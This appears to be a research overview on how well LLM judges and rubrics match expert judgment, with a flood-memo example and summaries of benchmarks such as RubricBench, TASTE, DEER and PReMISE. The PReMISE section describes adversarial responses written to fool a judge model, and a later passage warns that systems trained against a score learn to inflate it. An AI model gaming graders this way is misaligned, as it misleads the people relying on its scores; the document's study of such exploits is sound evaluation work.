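A fifth set, HelpSteer2, rates answers individually, so it has no comparable figure. The program predicted those ratings only slightly better than chance.

RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove such clues. It kept the better answers from being longer overall than the worse ones, so that a preference for length would not help. But this made the better answer the shorter one in 59.7 percent of pairs, so a grader that always chose the shorter answer would beat chance. RM-Bench did better by including each answer in three styles, which made style a much less useful clue.

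The high figure for MT-Bench is harder to interpret because its labels are human votes. The voters may have been swayed by length, or the longer answers may have been better. The clues also seem to differ between sets. Only two of the 20 possible transfers between sets could be tested, and in both, a program trained on one set did much worse on the other, with kappas of 0.157 and 0.109.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called validation power, which is how much better people do than the surface-only program:

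validation power = people's agreement with the labels − the program's agreement with the labels

If people matched a set's labels 80 percent of the time and the program matched them 67 percent, the validation power would be 13 percentage points. A score of 68 percent on that set would not show whether a judge model understood the answers or just responded to their length.

Lyu and Thompson found the same problem with workplace tasks. Their best judge model ranked 65.8 percent of response pairs in the same order as the worker. A simple statistical model using only the word frequencies in each response, trained on 36,649 of the workers' ratings, reached 64.3 percent. Some of that accuracy may have come from recognising which AI system wrote each response, since the same systems appeared in the training and test data.

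Agreement across a whole set of work can also hide a bias towards one of the systems being compared. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which, for many measures of agreement, the risk of declaring a false difference between systems was highest when agreement between people and the judge model was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that less random noise makes a small, consistent bias easier to mistake for a real difference. If a grader ranked memos almost exactly as hydrologists did but added a fifth of a point to those written by one system, the correlation would barely change. Over a thousand memos, the added points could make that system look reliably better than an equally good rival.

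## Whether the fault lies in the rubric or in the model applying it

Once an evaluator knows that a grader's scores for flood memos differ systematically from the hydrologists', the next step is to find the cause. A new rubric will not help if the judge model misreads the memos, but it is needed if the current one covers only length and style, because a better judge model would still score only those.

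### Three possible causes

The fault might lie in the rubric, in the judge model, or in a lack of knowledge that the experts have. An evaluator can test each possibility by changing one thing and judging the same memos again:

| Possible cause | Example | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rubric has the wrong criteria | It has no criterion for accuracy | Give the same judge model an expert's rubric | The grader picks the better memo more often |
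| The judge model applies good criteria badly | It passes a memo that leaves out the main uncertainty, although the rubric requires it | Have a competent person apply the same rubric | The person catches the omission |
| The necessary knowledge is missing from both | Engineers moved a river gauge in 1998, so its older readings are misleading, but only local hydrologists know | Tell the judge model about the gauge | The grader catches the error only after that |

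The tests can overlap. If a hydrologist adds the criterion "Corrects for the gauge's move in 1998", the new rubric gives the judge model a fact as well as a requirement. To separate the two, the evaluator could give the model the fact but keep the old rubric. If the model still passes memos that ignore the move, it needed the criterion as well as the fact.

Few studies have run this whole experiment, but several have run parts of it.

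### Giving the same model a better rubric

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) swapped rubrics while keeping the judge model the same. They used 1,147 pairs of answers to requests about subjects such as coding, science and everyday life. Humans had labelled the better answer in each pair. They chose pairs likely to mislead a grader, such as those in which the worse answer was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident.

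For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Seven judge models then picked the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human one. The table shows how often they were right:

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
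| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing a model's own rubric with the human one raised its accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points and cut its errors by half to two-thirds. Nothing else changed, so this is strong evidence that the models' rubrics caused most of those errors.

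Zhang and colleagues compared rubrics from five generation methods with the human criteria to see what was wrong with the generated ones. The methods recovered only 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and 54 to 76 percent of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubric. The method with the best coverage started from general criteria that people had chosen. But in the documentation study, generated rubrics covered nearly all of the maintainers' criteria, so the size of the gap evidently depends on the task or the method.

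Zhang and colleagues also rated individual criteria for strictness and for how necessary they were to the request. They found that 13.7 percent of the generated criteria were strict but unnecessary, compared with 8.4 percent of the human ones.

One user asked for a Java program to convert SQL database queries to MongoDB's format, covering "all the cases". Covering every case is unrealistic, and the human rubric required the answer to admit this, state which cases it would cover and write code for those. The model's rubric instead required a particular software library that the user had not mentioned. Using that rubric, the judge model rejected an answer that acknowledged its limits and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle everything.

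Another user asked how much 120,000 would earn in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3 percent won. A flood-memo rubric with this fault would favour a memo that gave a precise estimate based on a guess over one that pointed out the missing data.

Sampling more generated rubrics did not raise the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash as a judge, which stayed at about 57 percent. With just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, its accuracy was 75.4 percent.

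Even with the full human rubrics, most of the judge models were wrong about 15 percent of the time. Some of these errors came from applying the criteria badly. One request was for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge model marked both answers as failing the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five criteria. In another case, it marked an answer as lacking the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. GPT-4o mini made the most errors, which suggests that weaker models apply a good rubric less well. People could also reasonably disagree about some of the labels, so not every error is the judge model's fault.

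The study probably overstates how much a human rubric would help with ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately chose misleading pairs. The benefit was much smaller in Deng and colleagues' study of health conversations, where physicians' rubrics identified the better answer only slightly more often than the best generated rubrics did.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, found a related weakness when an AI agent had to design a whole test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 created benchmarks for AI research agents, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, then attempted the best version of each:

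| Benchmark | Human guidance | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections | One sentence | 83.1 |
| | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Avoiding research ideas that have already failed | One sentence | 90.7 |
| | Detailed | 84.4 |

A score of 98 leaves almost no room to distinguish a good agent from a better one. An impossible task would also produce a low score, so the researchers accepted only versions that passed five quality checks by a judge model. The result fits the idea that models struggle to decide what to measure, but each benchmark had only ten tasks, and the figure without guidance comes from a single run. The detailed guidance also included source material, so the people giving it may have supplied knowledge as well as better questions.

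### When the preference appears without a rubric

A judge model may also have its own preferences, which would affect its verdicts whatever the rubric. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) looked for such a preference using AI-written analyses of 758 documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

One set of analyses came from a single prompt. The other came from a structured series of prompts, which told the model to bring out hidden assumptions, notice what was absent, find patterns and consider opposing arguments. Judge models from three families scored the structured analyses higher:

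| Judge model | Advantage of the structured version |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% to 32.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% to 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6% to 26.9% |

Four experts read the analyses without knowing which method had produced them. Two preferred the simple version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

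The judge models favoured the structured version most for bringing out assumptions, but the experts who preferred the simple version thought these passages stated the obvious. The paper attributes this disagreement to the difference between making things explicit and telling experts something new. Most of what documents on a specialised subject leave unsaid is already known to everyone in the field. A judge model may therefore credit an AI system with insight for spelling it out, even though an expert learns nothing from it.

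A flood memo for councillors might say that its estimate assumes future rainfall will resemble past rainfall. A judge model could reward this as revealing a hidden assumption, but a hydrologist would have learned it as a student. Councillors might not know it, and for them the sentence could be one of the most useful in the memo. A preference for explicitness is therefore a fault only if the grader is supposed to represent expert readers.

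To test whether the rubric had created the preference, the researchers asked models from two families to choose between the versions without one. The models chose the structured version 96.2 percent of the time, so the rubric probably did not create the preference. A different rubric might still counteract it, for instance by giving points only for claims that would be new to a specialist.

Four experts are too few to show which version experts in general prefer. One chose the structured version and two chose the other, but different experts could easily have split the opposite way. The panel is still large enough to cast doubt on the idea that experts share the models' near-unanimous preference for the structured version. If each expert had a 96.2 percent chance of choosing it, at most one of four would do so in only about one panel in 5,000. This comparison is rough because the models chose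 between individual pairs, while the experts' preferences are reported as overall verdicts.

The result suggests that the fault lies in the judge models rather than the rubric, but it does not show what the fault is. The models may have identified the assumptions as common knowledge and rewarded them anyway, or they may have lacked information about what surgeons and defence analysts take for granted. Asking the models which passages an expert would find obvious would help distinguish these explanations.

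### When the verdict hardly depends on the text

A judge model applies a rubric badly if its verdict stays the same when the text or the criterion changes in a way that matters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) began with an indirect sign of this problem. The researchers had a small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, mark AI answers against criteria from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, a collection of research questions. They then trained a separate program to predict each verdict from the criterion's wording alone.

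The program had no access to the answers, but it predicted the verdicts better than chance. It scored above 0.5, and in some cases above 0.8, on standard measures that run from 0 to 1, even after the researchers adjusted for one verdict being more common than the other.

This does not prove that the judge model ignored the answers. Some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers to a worried patient probably suggest seeing a doctor, and far fewer give an exact dose, so even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria.

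Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two tests that were more direct. In the first test, another small model wrote two answers to the same health question, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge model should have passed the first answer and failed the second, but it did so in only 37.7 percent of 493 pairs.

The other test kept the answer the same and replaced the criterion with its opposite. The verdict changed for 16.8 percent of answers by Google's Gemma and 32.2 percent of answers by Meta's Llama.

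These tests are better evidence that the judge model was at fault, because differences in difficulty between criteria cannot explain why its verdict stayed the same when an answer or criterion was altered. The exact rates are less certain. The small model that wrote the altered answers and criteria may have made mistakes, although the researchers checked them for quality. Reversing a criterion also does not always reverse the correct verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions doctors should fail both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "recommends against seeing a doctor".

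Qwen2.5-7B is also much weaker than the models that now do most grading. The judge models in *RubricBench* could not have reached 85 percent accuracy with human rubrics if they had been this unresponsive. But stronger models may miss subtler changes, such as the removal of hedges in Chen and colleagues' test.

### Judging research before anyone has done it

Experts sometimes rely on knowledge that is in neither the text nor the rubric. This is especially likely with a research proposal, because the reader has to estimate whether an experiment will work before anyone has tried it.

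In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well another expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The scores matched the preferences 77 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time among the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

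The 19 AI models scored between 41 and 60 percent when given the same written guidance as the researchers. The table shows how five of them did without that rubric, with it, and with examples of the researchers' judgments as well:

| Model | No rubric | Researchers' rubric | Rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 59% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 53% |
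| Claude Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46% | 48% | 54% |

The rubric helped Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 considerably, but no model came close to 77 percent with the rubric alone. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the differences between models are uncertain, but the gap between most models and the researchers is too large for that error to explain.

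Newer models did not do consistently better. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56 percent, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51 percent. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50 percent, but with only 92 pairs, even the lowest score, 41 percent, could be due to chance. A score reliably below 50 percent would suggest that a model's preferences were opposed to the researchers', since a model that only lacked knowledge should guess and score about 50 percent.

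The results differ sharply from those in *RubricBench*, where a human rubric raised most models above 80 percent. Each *RubricBench* rubric listed specific requirements for a single request, whereas the researchers in *TASTE* had general guidance for judging any proposal. Criteria written for each research question might therefore have helped the models more.

Part of the gap comes from models not following the rubric. Under the rubric, readers were supposed to judge each proposal on its merits, without considering how well it answered the original question. When two proposals addressed the same question, 42 percent of the models' explanations still relied mainly on how well they answered it, compared with 5 percent when the proposals addressed different questions.

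On the 18 same-question pairs, hiding the question raised the accuracy of five models by an average of 17 percentage points. Removing this distraction gave the models no new knowledge, so the improvement suggests a fault in how they applied the rubric, although the sample is small. On the other 74 pairs, Claude Fable 5 scored 69 percent when it saw the questions, not far below the researchers' 76 percent. That was the best result among 19 models, so it may be partly luck.

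The models also seem to have weighed the proposals' qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was easier to carry out and which was more novel. They then compared the answers with each model's overall preference and with the researchers' preferences:

| Model's view of the proposal | Correlation with its own preference | Correlation with researchers' preferences |
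|---|---|---|
| More important | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Easier to carry out | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| More novel | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

On novelty, the fault seems to lie partly with the models. Their judgements of novelty helped predict what the researchers liked, but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own choices. They relied heavily on their judgements of importance, which were much less useful predictors. The rubric is also partly at fault, because it included a penalty for work that added nothing to published research but did not specify how much credit a new idea should get.

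One finding is that experts value new information more than explicitness. Judge models can recognise some of what is new when asked about it directly, at least in AI safety, but they may know less about what is new to a hand surgeon, for example.

Other evidence suggests that knowledge does matter. Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 classify the causes of 129 disagreements between the researchers. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In another 9 percent, one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. So about a third of the disagreements involved knowledge or expectations from outside the proposal. Another 21 percent were about weighing qualities such as importance and novelty, and 17 percent came from one researcher misreading the text.

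Discussion seems to have helped researchers share this knowledge and correct misreadings. Their strongly confident judgments agreed with those of other researchers 59 percent of the time before discussion and 68 percent afterwards. If the disagreements had been mere noise, averaging the two discussion partners' scores would have been enough to produce this improvement, but it gave only 57 percent agreement. The samples were small, with 44 to 70 comparisons in each.

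The decisive test would be to give the models the missing knowledge and see whether they improved. Giving them examples of researchers' judgments was a partial version of this test, and the results were mixed. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, and Claude Opus 5 did worse with the examples than without them.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models apparently could not search the web. The ten-minute estimate is about right, as the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals. Longer reviews might change the labels as well as the models' scores. One researcher also supplied 38 of the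 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well models match one person's judgment.

Extra reasoning did help one model, Claude Fable 5, whose score rose from 48 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 60 percent at its highest. It received no new information at the higher setting, so some of its errors at the lower one must have come from failing to use information it already had.

Models do much better when they can find missing facts for themselves. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the models used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt by a human expert on each problem (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

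This fits the idea that a lack of knowledge limits how well models judge untested proposals. But designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals, and Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the *TASTE* study. A more direct test would give the same judge model the same pairs of proposals twice, once as written and once with results from a small pilot experiment for each proposal.

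## How to bring automated scores closer to expert judgment

To replace the rubric it inherited from its customer alerts, the water company would first have to decide what the new score is for. If a good score means that a flood memo can go to a council without a hydrologist reading it, the company needs a pass mark that hydrologists would agree with. If the score only has to warn the team that a software update has made the memos worse, it needs to fall when quality falls. Training the system against the score is the most demanding use, because the system will learn to write whatever raises the score.

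### Learning criteria from experts' comments

Experts often find it hard to list their criteria, but many have already left comments on drafts. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, turn those comments into a rubric. A language model reads the comments and writes a first version, with examples and a note of when each criterion applies. The method then improves it in a loop:

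1. A model receives the rubric and a passage that an expert commented on. It predicts the comment and lists the criteria it used.
2. A judge model scores the prediction from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the expert's concern and level of detail.
3. Another model revises the rubric, using each mismatch and the criteria behind it.

The researchers ran ten rounds, kept the rubric that did best on a separate set of comments, and tested it on new documents. Two of the nine tasks used real comments, on research proposals and on essays. For the other seven, a language model wrote the documents, and the comments came from existing rubrics. The table shows the average prediction scores:

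| Help given to the model | Proposals | Essays | Seven constructed tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.16 | 2.90 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.48 | 3.97 |
| First rubric | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| Refined rubric | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.60 | 4.93 |

Most of the improvement came from the constructed tasks, which had a definite rubric to recover. The gains on real comments were much smaller, and the gain on proposals was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs. A judge model did all the scoring, so experts might rate the predictions differently.

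Even so, the method produces a rubric that experts can read and correct. The rubric for proposals grew from five criteria to nine. One new criterion covers literature reviews that list papers without comparing or criticising them. In *Into the Unknown*, a scientist noticed a similar fault that the grader missed. But a single reviewer wrote all the comments on proposals, so some of the criteria may reflect that person's habits.

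The method also starts from passages that experts commented on, so it does not learn where a comment is needed. Margin comments may be a poor guide to missing topics, which have no passage to attach to, so the water company should also ask its hydrologists what the memos left out.

### Adding the expected answers

The criterion "Gives the correct flood frequency" is little help to a judge model without the correct figure. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in investment research, where the correct figure can change with every company filing.

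Experts write general guidance once, on matters such as what evidence is acceptable and how to divide the points. For each new question, an AI agent looks up or calculates the expected values, using only sources published by a set date, and drafts a rubric. A second agent, based on another company's model, reopens the sources and repeats the calculations. Ordinary software then enforces fixed rules, such as requiring the results that the question asks for to carry more than half of the points. If a rubric still fails the checks, a person takes over.

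Lee and colleagues compared the generated rubrics with expert-written ones from three finance benchmarks. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it required the same thing and gave the same expected value. The best alternative in each case was simply asking the same model to write a rubric:

| Benchmark | Expert criteria matched by FinAutoRubric | Matched by the best alternative | Average gap between FinAutoRubric and expert scores |
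|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 60.8% | 32.5% | 19.0 points |
| FrontierFinance | 40.7% | 32.9% | 22.2 points |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 80.8% | 46.4% | 19.2 points |

When expected values were ignored, two of the alternatives covered more of the experts' topics than FinAutoRubric did. But the results from one, Qworld, matched those from the expert rubrics least closely on which answers were better. Listing more topics does not help a grader tell a correct figure from a plausible wrong one.

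The last column shows the average difference, out of 100, between the same answers' scores under the generated and expert rubrics. The difference is around 20 points, which is too large for a team to keep its old pass mark when switching to generated rubrics.

Some of the expert rubrics also contained errors. Three in-house analysts compared the two kinds of rubric for 45 questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 comparisons and the expert one in 21, with 7 ties. This is evidence that the generated rubrics were usable, but analysts may prefer a rubric whose scores differ from those they would give themselves.

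The process is slow. On each question, the first agent can take up to an hour and the reviewing agents up to 50 minutes. The reviews seem to be worth much of that time, since the share of expert criteria matched on BigFinanceBench fell from 60.8 to 41.9 percent without them. However, agents can look up only answers that already exist. An agent could find the height of a past flood, but not how well a wetland will work if it hasn't been restored yet.

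### Giving the judge model expert guidance

In *RubricBench*, judge models did much better with good criteria than with their own, but a longer list of criteria is not always better. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had five judge models score 45 long research reports and compared the scores with ratings by two experts in each subject. The judge models first gave an overall score without a rubric. The researchers then added broad headings, then 101 detailed criteria that were the same for every report, and finally expert guidance for each task. The guidance listed what an adequate report should contain, as statements the judge models could check.

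In the table, the last column is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement for which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

| What the judge models had | Correlation with experts | Pairs of reports ranked the same way | Agreement between judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Broad headings added | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| 101 detailed criteria added | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
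| Expert guidance added | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| One expert compared with another | 0.81 | 79% | |

Adding the detailed criteria slightly lowered the correlation with experts. The drop was small compared with the differences between judge models, so the criteria do not appear to have helped, but the evidence that they did harm is weak. The expert guidance made a clearer difference, raising the correlation to 0.73 and halving the variation between judge models, though the correlation was still lower than between two experts.

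This is probably because the 101 criteria described good reports in general, while the guidance supplied knowledge about the subject. The water company could do the same by having a hydrologist write guidance for each river. The hydrologist might note that engineers moved a gauge in 1998, and the company could reuse the guidance for every memo about that river.

Grading cost about $0.50 to $1 per report, so the main expense is probably the experts' time. For each task, one expert wrote the guidance and another checked it. They adapted exam questions that came with answers and explanations, which was probably easier than writing guidance for an open question.

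A study from the research organisation RAND also found little benefit in breaking rubrics into smaller parts. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested several ways of using a rubric against expert grades. For school essays and replies to harmful requests, they compared a single prompt containing the whole original rubric with a version that a language model had split into weighted subcriteria. They also tried having a model rewrite the rubric in more detail. The table shows the average error for GPT-4.1 as a percentage of the grading scale:

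| Rubric | Essays | Replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in one prompt | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Split into subcriteria | 13.6% | 23.5% |
| Rewritten in more detail | 13.1% | 43.6% |

Splitting the rubric increased the error on both tasks for all five models tested. The researchers had tuned the weights on AI-written examples, which may explain some of the increase. Checking items one at a time did seem to help smaller models grade biology answers with long lists of required points, although it slightly increased the error for the two larger models.

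These models are now old, and newer ones may handle complicated rubrics better. It is still safest to start with the experts' own wording and to test any added detail against expert grades before relying on it.

### Reporting scores separately

An average can hide differences that matter to an expert. Han and colleagues scored AI systems on seven measures, including information integrity, which is based on whether cited sources support a report's claims. Two of the systems had almost the same average:

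| Measure, out of 10 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search | WebThinker, a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Format and style | 8.02 | 7.32 |
| Analytical soundness | 6.21 | 4.74 |
| Fulfilling the request | 5.54 | 4.38 |
| Information integrity | 2.11 | 6.09 |
| Average of all seven measures | 5.89 | 5.98 |

The two systems had similar average scores, but GPT-5.2 argued better and its claims were much harder to verify. The integrity check depends on the sources a report cites, so GPT-5.2's low integrity score does not mean that most of its claims were false.

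The water company could likewise replace its single "quality" score with separate results for each group of measures. For memo A, which the experts preferred but the inherited rubric marked down, they would look like this:

| Group | Result | Main user |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Pass | Everyone |
| Product | Accuracy 9, completeness 9, hedging 8, register 8 | The officer deciding whether to send the memo |
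| Process | Efficiency 4 | The team paying for computing |
| Style | Brevity 3, absence of machine style 5 | The editor |

Reporting the scores separately lets the editor shorten the memo without anyone mistaking its length for a flaw in the hydrology. This takes almost no extra work, since the grader has already produced the scores.

### Making fabrication a condition to pass

Fabrication needs a stricter penalty than a low score on one criterion. If accuracy makes up 40 percent of the total, a memo with an invented river reading could lose all its accuracy points and still score 60 out of 100. If the rubric instead makes the absence of fabrication a condition for passing, the memo fails regardless of its other scores, much as a submission to *Into the Unknown* had to pass a separate integrity check. DoGBench applies a milder version of this rule by capping edits with a critical fault at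 60 points.

A pass condition requires a reliable way to find fabrications. In the *DEER* system, a language model extracts factual claims from a report and compares them with the cited sources. It also checks uncited claims that depend on an earlier cited sentence. For example, if a report cited a source for the efficiency of a new solar cell and explained that efficiency in the next sentence, the system would look for the explanation in the same source.

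The version that Han and colleagues chose had an F1 of about 87 out of 100 against expert labels when judging whether sources supported claims. Checking 1,000 claims cost about a dollar. But even a low error rate causes trouble when one bad claim can fail a whole memo. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 2 percent of sound claims, and a memo contains 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

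1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

If the automated check decided alone, almost two-thirds of entirely sound memos would fail. It should therefore send suspicious claims to a person, who can decide whether any are fabricated. An unsupported claim may be true but badly cited, or it may be an honest mistake, which should be scored under accuracy.

The argument for a pass condition rests more on the seriousness of fabrication than on evidence that it improves agreement with experts.

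### Auditing the rubric and judge model together

The same rubric can work well with one judge model and badly with another, so an evaluator needs to test each rubric with the model that will use it. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that requires only a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge model using it might give high marks to a fluent reply that states a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30 days.

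Their audit has four tests:

- **Structure:** Does each criterion cover one behaviour, avoid contradictions, have a clear scope, describe high and low scores concretely, and ask only about things the judge model can see?
- **Reliability:** Do different judge models agree, does one model repeat its own verdicts, and do scores stay much the same when someone rewords the rubric?
- **Preference fit:** Does the rubric apply to the tasks it is meant for, and does it help the judge model pick the responses that people preferred?
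- **Resistance to gaming:** Can a response get a high score while violating the purpose of a criterion?

For the last test, one language model sees a criterion and writes a response intended to exploit it. The judge model scores the response, and a third model, which does not see the score, decides whether it really violates the criterion's purpose. The result is

fool rate = confirmed violations that score at least 7 out of 10 ÷ all attempts

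The researchers audited rubrics from six methods, including their own, on four collections of paired responses. The table shows three of the other methods, and the researchers' rubrics before and after two kinds of repair. Agreement is again Krippendorff's alpha:

| Rubrics | Structure, out of 5 | Agreement between judge models | Preferred response chosen | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
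| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| PReMISE, criteria reselected | 3.83 | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, criteria rewritten | 4.39 | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

No method did best on everything. Judge models using the Inverse CAI rubrics agreed fairly well but were fooled about half the time, so an evaluator who checked only agreement would have missed a serious weakness.

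The first fix is to remove criteria that separate responses but don't favour the ones people prefer. Length is a typical example, because the longer response may win only about half of the time. Removing these criteria raised the rate at which the rubric chose the preferred response from 65.0 to 68.6 percent, but did little to prevent gaming.

The second repair rewrites criteria using examples of the judge model's mistakes. A language model generates the changes, which can include a cap on the score, a list of things not to reward, or a rule that strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another. The system accepts a change only if it lowers the fool rate without reducing agreement between judge models too much. The fool rate fell from 46.4 to 36.0 percent, and agreement barely changed. Scoring with the rewritten rubrics favored the preferred response no more often than before, so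 a rubric with both faults may need both repairs.

These figures are only a rough guide to agreement with experts. The preferences came from general collections of AI responses, and AI supplied the labels for one of them, UltraFeedback. A team that wants to match hydrologists should use hydrologists' choices. The fool rate is also uncertain. When human annotators checked the violations that the third model reported, they confirmed only 72.7 percent, and a more skilful attacker might find exploits that this one missed. The smallest judge model, Qwen3-32B, did worse even with the reselected criteria than with no rubric.

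### Recording what the grader is for

An audit is more useful if the next team can see what it covered. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide 45 questions for evaluators who use judge models, grouped into five cards:

| Card | Examples of what evaluators should record |
|---|---|
| Context | The intended audience, the risks, and whether the data came from another project |
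| Evaluation criteria | What the criteria miss, and whether anyone has validated them for this task |
| Prototyping | Which models and prompts the team tried, and whether it changed the criteria afterwards |
| Pipeline | The model version, the prompt, the cost and how the final score is calculated |
| Evaluation | Results before averaging, known limitations and the harm that a wrong score could cause |

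The second card would have helped the water company when it reused its rubric for customer alerts, because the team would have had to explain why efficiency, brevity and an absence of machine style were suitable criteria for advice about floods. The third card guards against a less obvious problem, which is that a team's final test may be much less independent than it appears if the team keeps changing the criteria until the scores look right.

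Filling in the cards takes much less time than collecting expert ratings, but it cannot replace them, because a team could truthfully record that it had never validated its criteria and still use the scores.

### Keeping experts for a sample and for judgments of merit

Experts do not have to read every memo to keep a check on the grader. They can judge a random sample, with two hydrologists rating some of the same memos so that the team knows how well experts agree. If the grader matches a hydrologist's verdict on a share *p* of *n* memos, the 95 percent margin of error is approximately

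1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 80 percent agreement on 50 memos, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. With 200 memos, it is about 6 points. Fifty memos may be enough to reveal a badly flawed grader, but not to choose between two good ones.

The team should also have a hydrologist read some of the highest-scoring memos, since a bad memo that passes can do more harm than a good one held back for review. These extra memos are not a random sample, so the team should leave them out of the agreement figure.

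Non-experts are not an adequate substitute for experts. Dev and colleagues had three non-experts grade essays and another three grade biology answers with the experts' rubrics. Their average error was 15.9 percent on essays and 18.7 percent on biology, compared with 13.4 and 12.0 percent for GPT-4.1. After the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, only the difference on essays was statistically significant. The groups were tiny, but these results give little reason to think a non-expert would catch the automated grader's mistakes. GPT-4.1 also cost less than a thousandth as much, but the researchers still recommend checking automated graders against subject experts before using them.

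Experts should also keep the final say on merit, such as whether a memo's main recommendation is wise. The grader in *Into the Unknown* matched only about half of the scientists' criticisms about quality and impact. *FinAutoRubric* accepts any well-supported conclusion on open questions. That is sensible for a grader, but if one memo made a well-supported case for a levee and another for a wetland, the council would still need advice on which to build.

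### When a higher score does not mean better work

The most serious limit on these remedies appears when developers use a rubric to improve a system. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change that affects the score on one rubric has the same effect on another. They took 105 health conversations from HealthBench, each with a physician-written rubric, and had three language models write rubrics for the same conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra answered each conversation, then edited its answer to pass or fail every criterion in one rubric. A judge model scored the original and edited answers with the other rubric.

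The researchers measured how much of the possible change carried over:

transfer = net number of criteria that changed in the intended direction ÷ number that could have changed

Suppose an answer misses four of the physicians' criteria. If editing it to satisfy a generated rubric makes it meet one of those four without failing any it met before, the transfer is 25 percent.

| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
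|---|---|
| Fail the generated rubric | It lost about 55 to 70 percent of the physicians' criteria it had met |
| Fail the physicians' rubric | It lost about 40 to 65 percent of the generated criteria it had met |
| Pass the generated rubric | It gained 11 percent of the physicians' criteria it had missed with Claude Opus 5's rubrics, and showed no clear gain with the other two models' |
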